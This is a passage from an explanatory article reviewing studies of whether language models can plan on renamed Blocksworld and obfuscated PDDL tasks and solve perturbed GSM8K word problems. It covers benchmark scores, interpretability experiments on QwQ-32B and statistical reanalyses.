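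Misleading meanings don't seem to have been the main problem either, since GPT-4 solved twice as many problems with words like "feast" as with random strings, which have no meaning to mislead it. Random strings do pose a different difficulty for a model, though, because they break into many tokens.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in the same month. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week:

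| Test | Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Plain, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |

The model's score fell by 45 percentage points when the words changed, so it was still using the original words. But it solved more than half of the problems in a test on which no ordinary model had solved 5%. The group wrote the random-string version as a new test in case the misleading words, public since 2022, were in the training data. The model scored lower still on this version, but that doesn't establish contamination, because the version also replaced English sentences with PDDL, the formal language that planning researchers use to describe problems.

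Performance fell most on the longer problems, even though none of their words were replaced. Their shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps, and most of the ones the model solved needed fewer than 28. A reliable general procedure would not fail so soon. However, one wrong step ruins a plan, so even a model with the right method would do worse as plans got longer.

The group also altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for the other 54.

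Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as a system apparently trained to be an approximate reasoner. They still criticised o1 for being unreliable and expensive, and for giving no guarantee of a correct answer.

### Harder problems and newer models

Those scores come from models that their developers have long since replaced. A later paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised in 2026 to include newer models), used much harder problems. The researchers generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps.

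Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a standard program checked its plan. The obfuscated version replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts with random strings. Both versions were in PDDL, so this comparison avoids the change of format in Mystery Blocksworld.

Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes per task. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track in the 2023 competition. Earlier studies of language models had often used LAMA, an older planner.

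| Solver | Plain, of 360 | Obfuscated, of 360 | Drop as a share of the plain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more plain tasks than any of the planners, and without meaningful names it still came within three tasks of the best planner. This clearly contradicts the prediction that renaming would leave language models unable to plan. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from 2025, still fits that prediction, but the reasoning models don't, even those that solved far fewer tasks after the renaming.

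Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. On plain tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 in Childsnack but lost 16 to 31 in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles. Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks is too big for chance, since it would be significant at the usual threshold under McNemar's test however the individual results were paired. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 14 is less certain, because it would be significant only if no more than 44 tasks changed result between the two versions. The domain totals show that at least 22 did, but the number could be higher because gains and losses within a domain cancel out in the totals. Some results seem to vary by chance, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks and only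 35 plain ones.

Familiar names still helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in another way, since it wrote far more working on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A score alone doesn't show this extra effort. One would expect roughly the same of a person who had a sound method but had to keep looking up what the symbols meant.

### Did Gemini recognise the problems?

Fresh tasks prevent a model from recalling the exact plan, but all eight domains have been public for years. Gemini 3.1 Pro's working shows that it often identified the domain behind the random strings. For example, it might infer Sokoban from a description of one unnamed object pushing others around a grid. Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting a floor), Sokoban and Transport, but never in Childsnack, Miconic (an elevator), Rovers or Spanner (collecting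 spanners to tighten nuts).

If Gemini kept its score only by recognising domains and recalling how to solve them, it should have done much worse in the four it didn't recognise. Adding up the results by domain gives a rough test of this. The team did not report whether the two other models in the table recognised the domains.

| Model | Four domains Gemini recognised, plain → obfuscated | Four domains Gemini did not recognise, plain → obfuscated |
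|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group when they were obfuscated. In the domains that it apparently hadn't recognised, it solved 134 obfuscated tasks, 95% as many as in the plain versions, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Recognising the domains may still have helped Gemini in the other group. GPT-5 lost 41% of its plain score in those four domains and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%, far more than in the remaining domains. Names seem to matter more in the four, perhaps because they depend on spatial layouts that are hard to follow without names. Gemini might have lost as much if it hadn't recognised the domains, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did.

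Gemini may also have recognised more than its visible working shows. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's public interface returns only a summary of the model's working. To learn whether a model turns strange symbols back into blocks, researchers have to look inside it, as some have done with the open reasoning model QwQ-32B.

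Recognising a task isn't enough to solve it. A model that has identified Sokoban still has to solve a new puzzle, which may have dozens of boxes, but it can use a method it already knows. In Blocksworld, Gemini's working often puts all the blocks on the table and builds up from there.

### Blocksworld as a graph

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, rewrote the whole description of Blocksworld as a puzzle about a graph. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. Each block becomes a node, with an arrow leading to it from whatever it rests on. The table becomes a fixed root node, and the hand becomes a transfer node with room for one arrow.

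In this form, the plan for the three-block problem is to detach C from A, attach C to the root, detach B from the root, attach B to C, detach A from the root and attach A to B. There are no towers in the description, so a model can use what it learned from text about stacking blocks only if it recognises that the graph represents stacks.

The team gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example and a series of growing problems in both forms. In one series the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks to rearrange all increased together. Gemini solved 16 of these 33 problems as blocks and 14 as graphs, which looks like almost no difference. Pairing the results shows something else:

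| Length of shortest plan | Solved both | Blocks only | Graph only | Solved neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 536 steps (17 problems) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 540 to 1,284 steps (16 problems) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Given the problems as blocks, Gemini solved every one until the shortest plan reached 502 steps. Given them as graphs, it failed half of the problems it had solved as blocks, including the smallest, which needed 22 steps. The familiar description clearly helped on these problems. But Gemini also solved six long problems as graphs, where it had solved none as blocks, and the loss of helpful words can't explain that improvement.

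Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the graph form may prompt deeper structural reasoning. A more mundane explanation is that the model finished its answer more often with the graph form. Their results list no plan for eight of the 16 long problems in the block form, but they list one for every graph problem.

A second series kept the towers short and increased the number of blocks that had to end up in a single new tower. According to the main text, failures in the graph form begin at around 90 such blocks, but the detailed results show failures at 29 and 34. In the block form, the first listed failure is at 89, but only 20 of the 43 problems are listed. Those 20 include all 14 that Gemini solved as blocks, so it must have failed the 23 that are missing, and some of those probably had fewer than 89 such blocks. The totals, 14 solved as blocks and 13 as graphs, are more reliable than any exact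 point at which failures began.

In both forms, Gemini solved problems far too large for it to have memorised the answers. The length of its working grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step, and the failures clustered among the longest workings. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model carries out a procedure one step at a time until it runs out of room. The evidence fits that account but doesn't exclude others, because any method that writes out every action needs more tokens for a longer plan.

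The graph form still contains helpful language, however. "Attach", "detach" and "leaf" are ordinary words that describe what the actions do, unlike "feast" or a random string, and this probably matters. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), GPT-4o had to write programs that could solve any task in a given domain. It struggled when names carried no information but still coped when a new story with sensible names replaced the old one.

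A sample answer in Bohnet and colleagues' paper also hints that the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. The question labels its nodes with the letter n, but the answer uses b, which stands for blocks in the other version. This may be only a mistake made in preparing the paper.

### A model that still depends on the names

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a much larger effect. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced the names of actions and facts in stages:

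| Names replaced | Problems solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The shortest plans stayed the same throughout, and the model never declined to answer. It made more malformed moves and tried more forbidden actions. With only 40 problems, the individual steps mean little, but the overall fall of 27.5 percentage points is substantial.

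Debnath and colleagues' results differ from Corrêa and colleagues' mostly because of the model and how much it could write. Debnath and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model from 2024. They gave it the PDDL files without a solved example, told it to think step by step but output only the plan, and capped its output at 2,048 tokens. The checker required every line to be a valid action, so any working the model wrote down could have made its answer count as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write tens of thousands of tokens before it answered.

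These conditions and the result resemble those of 2023. The result shows that an ordinary model relies heavily on names when it has no room to work through the problem, but it doesn't show that reasoning models do. Debnath and colleagues explicitly make no claim about closed frontier models.

Even for Qwen, the size of the effect is uncertain. On separate sets of 40 problems, it solved 30.0% of the plain problems and 35.0% of the renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues offer no explanation. The two sets contained different problems, so this doesn't refute the paired result, but it shows how much results can vary on tests this small.

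The choice of new names may also matter. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a way to train one language model to invent names that mislead another. Tests with such names measure how badly a model can fail under attack, but are less informative about how it copes with a vocabulary that is merely new.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because most models scored below 65% on its tests of the separate skills that planning requires, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. This seems inconsistent with valid plans of more than 200 steps, since every action in such a plan must have been possible when the model chose it. The results may be compatible because a planner needs to find only one useful action at a time, which is easier than listing every possible action.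 The models that Kokel and colleagues tested may also have been weaker.

### Cost, guarantees and shortest plans

Kambhampati's group complained in 2024 that o1-preview was a wasteful way to plan. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each. Classical planners still need far less memory. Those in Corrêa and colleagues' test ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes on specialised chips.

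This is a strong reason to use a classical planner for a problem already written in PDDL. It has little bearing on generalisation, because a slow and expensive procedure can still be general.

The lack of a guarantee is more relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 11 of the 45 plain Blocksworld tasks, even though the method it often used can solve them all. It seems to have a general procedure but not to carry it out reliably at every length. The planner Scorpion Maidu failed 16 of the same tasks by running out of time or memory, so failure on large problems isn't by itself evidence against having a general procedure. But when a planner fails it returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks complete and doesn't work.

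A checking program can catch such plans. Kambhampati has long recommended pairing a language model with a checker that rejects bad plans and prompts the model for new ones, and his group reports that one such pairing solved 82% of a set of plain Blocksworld problems. But a checker can't make the model find a plan, and it can't confirm that none exists. Impossible problems were a weakness of o1-preview, and Corrêa and colleagues' test did not cover them because it counted only the plans that models found.

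It also accepted valid plans of any length. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at that task. Bohnet and colleagues appear to report the opposite. In their first series, all of Gemini 3 Pro's successful plans were as short as possible, while a planner designed to find shortest plans solved none of the problems.

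The results are compatible once one looks at the problems. In Bohnet and colleagues' main series, no tower contained more than one of the blocks needed for the goal. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

$$C = 2\sum_{b} d(b) + 2(g - 1)$$

where $g$ is the number of blocks in the goal tower and $d(b)$ the number of blocks on top of block $b$ at the start. In the smallest problem of the first series, one of the two goal blocks has seven blocks above it and the other has three. Removing ten blocks takes 20 steps and placing one goal block on the other takes two, making 22. Simply clearing each goal block and stacking it in order gives the shortest plan, so there is no need to search for a better one. The planners, which do search, had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with the half-hour that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

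When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the simple, familiar method no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini solved 18 of these 50 problems, but only five of its plans were as short as possible. LAMA solved ten, but it did better on some of the small ones. With eight towers, it found the shortest plan, which took 84 steps, while Gemini's plan took 110.

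## Inside a model that solves renamed Blocksworld

Gemini's scores don't show how it solved the renamed problems, and outsiders see only a summary of its reasoning. But anyone can read and change the numbers inside an open model as it works. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, did both with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights.

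The experiment used 300 Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks each, and 15 sets of replacement names. One was the original set, with "attack" and "feast", and Anthropic's Claude helped generate the other 14. QwQ solved 96% of the plain puzzles and 35% of those renamed with the original set, writing about 3,600 tokens per plain puzzle and 16,200 per renamed one. Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model that Alibaba trained further to make QwQ, solved 21% of the plain puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

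### The choice of names

The same puzzles were much harder under some names than under others. The table includes a few of the five sets the team added later.

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% (35% in another of the paper's tables) |
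| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues think names are most harmful when they form a coherent story of their own, such as gardening or a trial, because their usual meanings are then harder for the model to ignore. This fits most, but not all, of the table. The cooking words are just as coherent as the gardening words, yet QwQ did slightly better with them than its average of 25% on the main sets (excluding the random strings). "Connect" and "disconnect" describe stacking and unstacking rather well, yet their set was among the two worst.

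A test with a single set of names can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a model depends on names in general. Someone who tested QwQ only with gardening words would have reported that it almost never solves renamed puzzles. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* describes a model that invented names and was rewarded whenever the target model's plan failed. The resulting names cut planning success by more than 70%. The target models still seemed to partly understand the renamed rules, but they reasoned worse with them.

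With the random strings, by contrast, QwQ recognised the task as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into ordinary actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that its training data contained some version of the renamed test. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the team saw no sign that QwQ recognised the task behind "attack" and "feast", which had been public since 2022. Perhaps QwQ had trained on puzzles with random strings in particular. The lack of misleading meanings can't be the whole explanation, since "flixate" and "grample" have no meaning either. The team left the random strings out of the rest of the analysis, which covers the other 14 sets.

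### Extracting a representation

Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the model's internal representation of the token at that layer, and it depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself. "Attack" can therefore have a different representation in a block puzzle than in a war report.

Core Francisco Park and colleagues demonstrated such a change in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed a model a long sequence of these words, each a neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model's representations of the words rearranged to match the grid.

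Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted this method to QwQ's working. Every 200 tokens, they looked back over a short stretch of text, found every mention of an action and averaged its representations. At a given layer and point in the working, the representation of action $a$ under the set of names $N$ is

$$r_a^N = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} h_i\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of mentions, $|s|$ the number of tokens in mention $s$, and $h_i$ the list of numbers for token $i$.

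This average still includes whatever all four action names have in common, such as an association with gardening. The team removed it by centring, which means subtracting the mean of the four actions:

$$\tilde{r}_a^N = r_a^N - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}^N$$

They then averaged each action over the 14 sets of names:

$$\bar{r}_a = \frac{1}{14}\sum_N \tilde{r}_a^N$$

Features peculiar to one set of names should largely cancel out, leaving what the action has in common under all of them.

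Suppose there were only two actions and each representation had only two numbers. Under one set of names, "attack" (pick up) is (9, 3) and "succumb" (put down) is (9, 1). Under another, "illuminate" (pick up) is (2, 7) and "silence" (put down) is (2, 5). The numbers for "attack" and "illuminate" look unrelated, even though both words mean "pick up". The mean is (9, 2) for the first set and (2, 6) for the second. Subtracting each set's mean from its representations gives (0, 1) for both words for "pick up" and (0, −1) for both words for "put down".

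### Different names, similar representations

The team compared representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As QwQ worked, its representations of the same action under different names became more similar. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the point where the model usually moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them.

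At the start of a plain puzzle, QwQ's representations of the ordinary action words had almost no similarity to the ones it later formed for the replacement names, but they moved towards them as it worked through the puzzle. This means the replacement names did not simply take on the everyday meaning of "pick up". Even with familiar words, the model seems to build up a representation of what each action does in the puzzle.

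Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that the representations of different actions became increasingly dissimilar. They interpret this as a sign that the model was learning to tell the actions apart, but centring alone produces much of the effect. The four centred representations add up to zero, so when a word becomes more similar to the average for its own action, it must become less similar overall to the other three.

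The shared representation may also be shallower than an understanding of the rules. "Stack" and "unstack" involve two blocks, while "pick up" and "put down" involve one. The team found that "stack" and "unstack" had more similar representations, so the model may partly be encoding how many blocks follow each word. It must also encode something else, because the four actions formed separate clusters in the deeper layers.

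Convergence is also not enough to solve the puzzles. Another reasoning model, a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, showed similar convergence but solved only 8% of the puzzles with the original replacement names. When QwQ's base model read the working that QwQ had written, its representations changed in much the same way as QwQ's, only a little more slowly. The team concludes that language models in general can adapt like this, and that reasoning models gain an advantage by writing enough text to make use of it. However, QwQ had already worked out much of what the words meant in the text the base model read. The comparison therefore shows that the base model can absorb the meanings from such text, but not that it could have worked them out itself.

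### Injecting later representations into earlier reasoning

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that later layers of a model may not use information that researchers can read from an earlier one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example from a test of truthful and deceptive answers. Some internal features helped a detector classify the model's activity, but removing them affected the model's output much less than removing features that the model relied on.

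Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same problem with Park's hidden grids. Open models formed an internal map of the grid. The team then gave them examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the models succeeded only about 40% of the time. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule but struggled to apply it to a map they had formed themselves.

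To test whether QwQ uses its adapted representations, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave them to the model early. They took representations from around the 7,000th token of working on 40 solved puzzles. On 100 other puzzles, they blended these into the representations of the matching action and state words between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own representation and $v$ is the injected one. The team rescaled the result to the original length of $h$ and let the model finish the puzzle.

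The puzzle, the names and the earlier working are the same with and without the injection, so a reliable difference in accuracy must come from the change to the representations. A correlation can't establish this because easier puzzles, for example, might lead to both clearer representations and more correct answers, even if the representations contributed nothing to the answers.

The table gives the average change in accuracy over the 14 sets of names, in percentage points, with its standard error.

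| Layer | Representations from the same names | Representations averaged over all names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 ± 0.8 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| 30 | +0.6 ± 1.3 | +1.4 ± 1.2 |
| 40 | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +1.4 ± 0.6 |
| 50 | +0.4 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.6 |

Injecting random numbers of the same overall size at layer 20 changed accuracy by −0.4 ± 1.1 points. The averaged representations did at least as well as those from the names in use, although those names contributed only a fourteenth of each average. This suggests that the benefit came from information about the actions rather than about particular words.

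The effect is small, however, and the evidence for it is not strong. QwQ's average accuracy rose from about 25% to 27% at best. The paper also reports an 11-point gain on the "attack" set, but that is the best result from four layers, and choosing the best exaggerates the effect. Both results at layer 20 and the averaged one at layer 40 passed the team's significance test, which was only for improvements. Only the layer 40 result would pass a test that also allowed for declines, and none would pass after a standard correction for making eight comparisons. The team also tested each result against no injection rather than against the random numbers.

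A further control weakens the result at layer 40. The team shuffled the representations, so that "pick up" might receive the one for "stack". Shuffling reduced accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if it matters which representation each action receives. From layer 30 onwards, though, the shuffled representations helped about as much as the correct ones, at least on the smaller selection of names and layers tested. In the lowest layers, even random numbers improved accuracy, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings of the words.

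Removing the adapted representations gave clearer evidence. When the team subtracted them between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, accuracy fell by 2.9 ± 1.1 points more than when they subtracted shuffled ones. But QwQ still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles when every action word had the same representation during that stretch, so it must have drawn much of what it needed from elsewhere, probably from the text it had already written.

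Together, the experiments make it likely that the adapted representations help QwQ a little, but they don't show how it finds a plan. In the modular addition network, by contrast, deleting the trigonometric components reduced performance to chance.

### Keeping track of the blocks

To find a plan, a planner has to know what each action does and where the blocks are after every step. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined whether a model that learns to write plans also learns to keep track of the blocks. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, on about 22,000 plans for problems with ordinary names and three to five blocks. Some copies learned from a classical planner's plans, some from random valid moves, and some from random moves that never returned to an earlier arrangement.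 On new problems of the same size, 97% to 100% of the copies' plans reached the goal.

The team then trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a yes-or-no fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. From the middle layers upwards, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed action was valid. They could also predict whether the hand was empty, but they were poor at predicting which block was on which. This is odd, because unstacking A from B is valid only if A is on B. The model may work out such a fact when an action depends on it, without representing the full arrangement of blocks. The probes may also have done poorly because, for any given pair of blocks, the answer is nearly always no.

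The models' probabilities gave a different result. The table shows how often a model assigned every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one, and how often its plans reached the goal on problems larger than any it was trained on.

| Training plans | Valid actions all rated higher, 3 to 5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 80% | 0% | 0% |
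| Random moves without returns | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Classical planner's plans | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The model that was best at telling valid actions from invalid ones solved none of the larger problems, probably in part because its training sequences had at most five moves. Yet even in this model, the probes detected valid actions accurately on the larger problems. As with the hidden grids, the model contained the information but didn't turn it into a correct answer. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use what the probes find. Testing this would require an intervention like the injections into QwQ.

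### Beyond one 32-billion-weight model

Kharlapenko and colleagues found the same convergence in three other reasoning models and one further base model, with 32 to 49 billion weights, so the convergence isn't unique to QwQ. They report successful injections only for QwQ, and only on four-block puzzles with a small, fixed set of actions. The base model broke down over such long texts when they tried the injections on it. They expect similar results in other tightly defined planning puzzles, but leave open whether the same holds for open-ended mathematics.

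The findings may also not apply to the strongest models. QwQ dates from March 2025 and failed most of the renamed four-block puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' much harder obfuscated tasks. Gemini could be adapting its representations more effectively, or relying more on its written working. Bohnet and colleagues say that testing whether internal representations add to the benefit of written working would require access to the model's activations.

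Lepori and colleagues tested four closed reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their hidden layouts. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The researchers examined two Gemini models further, and both applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt spelled out the layout. Long written reasoning had not reliably overcome the difficulty of using a structure that the model had to infer.

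## School mathematics with changed numbers and added clauses

Some of QwQ's trouble with renamed blocks came from the names, since "plant" and "prune" are odd words for moving a block. A tester can change a school word problem more gently, by renaming the person in the story or changing 44 kiwis to 51, and it will still be written in ordinary English. If a model solves the original but not the new version, strange vocabulary can't be the reason.

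The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the strongest models scored about 95% on it. The questions had been public since 2021, so part of that score might come from models having seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the test questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each.

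### One problem, fifty versions

In one template, a woman gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls. The solver must work out how many balls were in the tube from the numbers of blocks, animals and rings and the total number of toys, including the balls. In the original question, there are 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and 62 toys in total, so the answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

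The template replaces the name and the numbers with variables. Each number has a range, and a condition requires the parts to add up to the total. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the tube holds 90 balls.

Długosz and colleagues print an answer that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave to this version. The model added the three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from that, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. Even with the correct sum, it would have got −90 because it subtracted the wrong way round, but a score doesn't distinguish this mistake from the addition error.

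### The original results

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. They arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100, with one version of every template in each set. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses to the questions. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the total further to $18.

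| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One clause longer | Two clauses longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 13.1% | 4.0% |

Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, but changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied from set to set, by over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match a question to solution steps in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

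The longer questions are weak evidence for this, because they are harder for anyone. Gemma's results are slightly stronger evidence. The first extra clause cut its score by 14% and the second by 39%, whereas a constant chance of error at each step would produce roughly equal cuts. But the second clause may simply be harder, and o1-preview handled both. The team also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, after which it did slightly better on questions of that length but worse on those with two extra clauses.

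Two of the largest changes in the published results look like errors. Gemma-7b apparently fell from 50% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b rose from 61% to 74.6%. Each model's average on the new versions and spread across the 50 sets are identical to those of the version trained to follow instructions, although the two scored differently on the original questions. Somebody probably entered one model's results twice. When Długosz and colleagues reran the test, Gemma-7b went from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama-3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

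### The margin of error on 100 questions

A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly won't get exactly 95 on another hundred of the same difficulty. If it has a chance $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

That is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 99%. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate near 100%, gives 89% to 98%. For a model that scores 50%, the margin is almost 10 points either way. So o1-preview's fall from 96% to 92.7% could easily be due to chance.

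Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, applied this kind of reasoning to all 25 models. Only four showed a significant change in performance, and two of those were Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, whose figures are doubtful. When they analysed seven models from separate families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

They also did not find the variation between sets surprising. If Gemma2-9b had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with the actual 3.0.

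In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this is the wrong standard. They argued that someone who understands a school problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so results should hardly vary between its different versions. They showed that Gemma2-9b solved some of the original questions but failed renamed versions of them. This is a fair complaint about reliability, because variation can be harmful even if it is random. But it doesn't support the claim that models do worse on new versions than on familiar ones, because a model that makes random mistakes will vary between sets without favouring the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

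### Allowing for the difficulty of each question

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they had to treat every question as equally difficult. Długosz and colleagues had every answer from their rerun of 20 open models, so they could use a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates a separate difficulty for each template along with an effect shared by all of them. For a question from template $i$, the chance $p$ of a correct answer follows

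$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_i + bV$$

Here $a$ is the model's general level, $u_i$ is how much easier template $i$ is than average, and $V$ is 0 for the original question and 1 for a new version. The coefficient $b$ measures how much harder a question becomes from being a new version alone, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^b$. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this factor was 0.23. If phi-2 had a 90% chance on an original question, its odds would fall from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a chance of 67%.

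To find out how much of this could be luck, the team drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and re-estimated $b$. They did this 2,000 times for each model.

All eight statistically significant changes were drops, ranging from 6.9 to 20.3 percentage points. Only phi-2's drop remained significant after a correction for testing 20 models at once.

The other 12 models may also have been affected, since 19 of the 20 scored lower on the new versions. Llama-3-8B's drop of 7.6 points counts as statistically significant, while the instruction-trained version's drop of 7.1 doesn't. With only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a drop of a few points. A small general decline seems likely, but its cause is harder to establish.

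### Larger numbers

One possible explanation is that the new versions use larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the template for a problem about toys, which draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200. The original problem has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, so the template can never reproduce it.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift across the whole test. They measured the load of numbers in a question by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

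$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The original toy problem, which uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a score of 5.1, and the version with 238 toys has a score of 7.4. When the team added $\gamma$ to the mixed model, only four of the eight drops remained significant.

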